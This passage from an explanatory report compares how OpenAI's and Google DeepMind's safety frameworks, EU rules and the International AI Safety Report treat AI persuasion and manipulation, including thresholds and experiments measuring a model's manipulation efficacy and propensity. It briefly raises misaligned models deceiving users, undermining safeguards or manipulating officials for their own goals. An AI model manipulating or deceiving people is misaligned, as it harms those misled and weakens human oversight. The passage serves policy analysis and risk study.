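- **Measurable**, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm. This is doubtful. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves opinions, but in the petition experiments this did not predict what people would do.
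- **Severe**. A pandemic or a nuclear crisis could easily exceed the threshold, but a typical influence campaign would not.
- **Net new**, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. The Facebook posts that put Americans off vaccination in early 2021 did not need advanced AI. An AI adviser trusted by thousands of officials would be new, but there is far less evidence that it would cause harm.
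- **Instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Most persuasion fails this test because it fades within months. A forged warning that started a war would pass.

The criteria therefore exclude ordinary propaganda fairly easily, but not the scenarios that matter most for existential risk. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. This is true, but pandemics need them too, and OpenAI still tests whether its models can help with biological weapons.

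The framework still covers persuasion in part. Among OpenAI's areas for further research, "long-range autonomy" includes tricking people when a task requires it, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception by the model. OpenAI thus treats manipulation partly as a means to other harms, much as those who raise the double-counting objection recommend.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company will instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mainly target customers, and they offer less protection if the model itself is misaligned or if the company wants to influence its own users.

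Some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, after a security incident and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI said it would develop the framework further. But its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework.

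### Google DeepMind added what OpenAI had removed

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a "critical capability level" as the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

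This threshold is demanding but vague. It doesn't specify how many points an opinion must move or how long the change must last. If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind reviews the case that the model is safe before releasing it to the public.

The company told Axios in 2025 that it had developed new tests for this capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). Google DeepMind (2026) described the design in March. Researchers first measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with an AI that may or may not have explicit instructions to manipulate them. They then measure attitudes again, check what participants do, and explain the experiment to them. They assess both how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model tries it (propensity).

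Propensity is a useful addition because a very persuasive model that manipulates people only when instructed poses a different problem from one that does so unprompted. Like the other persuasion experiments, though, these tests are too short to show what would happen after people had trusted a model for years. Google DeepMind itself called the new level "exploratory".

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower warning levels in some areas of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, to catch less extreme risks sooner. This version places harmful manipulation under misuse by people and covers misaligned AI separately. An AI that manipulated officials for its own goals would therefore not fit neatly into the manipulation category.

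### European rules and the international report

OpenAI put manipulation back on its official list of risks in May 2026 because of the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI, lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and influence operations.

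The governance framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the company's own framework. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sets three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and describes its approach as "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

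Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because a model that writes one persuasive article looks harmless until someone uses it to write a thousand under false names. But monitoring often works only after some damage is done, as with the Russian campaign Dark Clark. OpenAI (2026) also said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company has accepted manipulation as a legal category without restoring it to the framework's list.

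The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence commissioned by 30 countries, published its second full edition in February 2026. The report lists the manipulation of public opinion among malicious uses of AI, alongside fraud and cyberattacks. It classifies dependence on a few AI providers separately, as a systemic risk. The report is meant to inform governments and doesn't set a threshold at which a company must stop.

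| Framework or report | Treatment of manipulation | Threshold for severe harm | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not tracked since April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Usage rules and misuse investigations, outside the framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | One of four systemic risks, with no levels | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Monitoring after release |
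| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A form of misuse, with a critical level | Added harm on a "severe scale" | Experiments with people |
| International AI Safety Report | A malicious use | None | Review of published evidence |

The two companies' positions on manipulation are closer than their announcements suggest, since both describe their work on it as exploratory and neither has published a numerical threshold for when a model is too persuasive. Their classifications also don't settle whether manipulation is an existential risk. OpenAI would classify a disaster that killed 5,000 people as severe, but it would be far smaller than a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

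Thresholds based on a single incident also suit bombs and viruses better than information. If AI slowly made it harder for people to agree on what was true, each year's harm might fall below every threshold, and no company would have to report anything.
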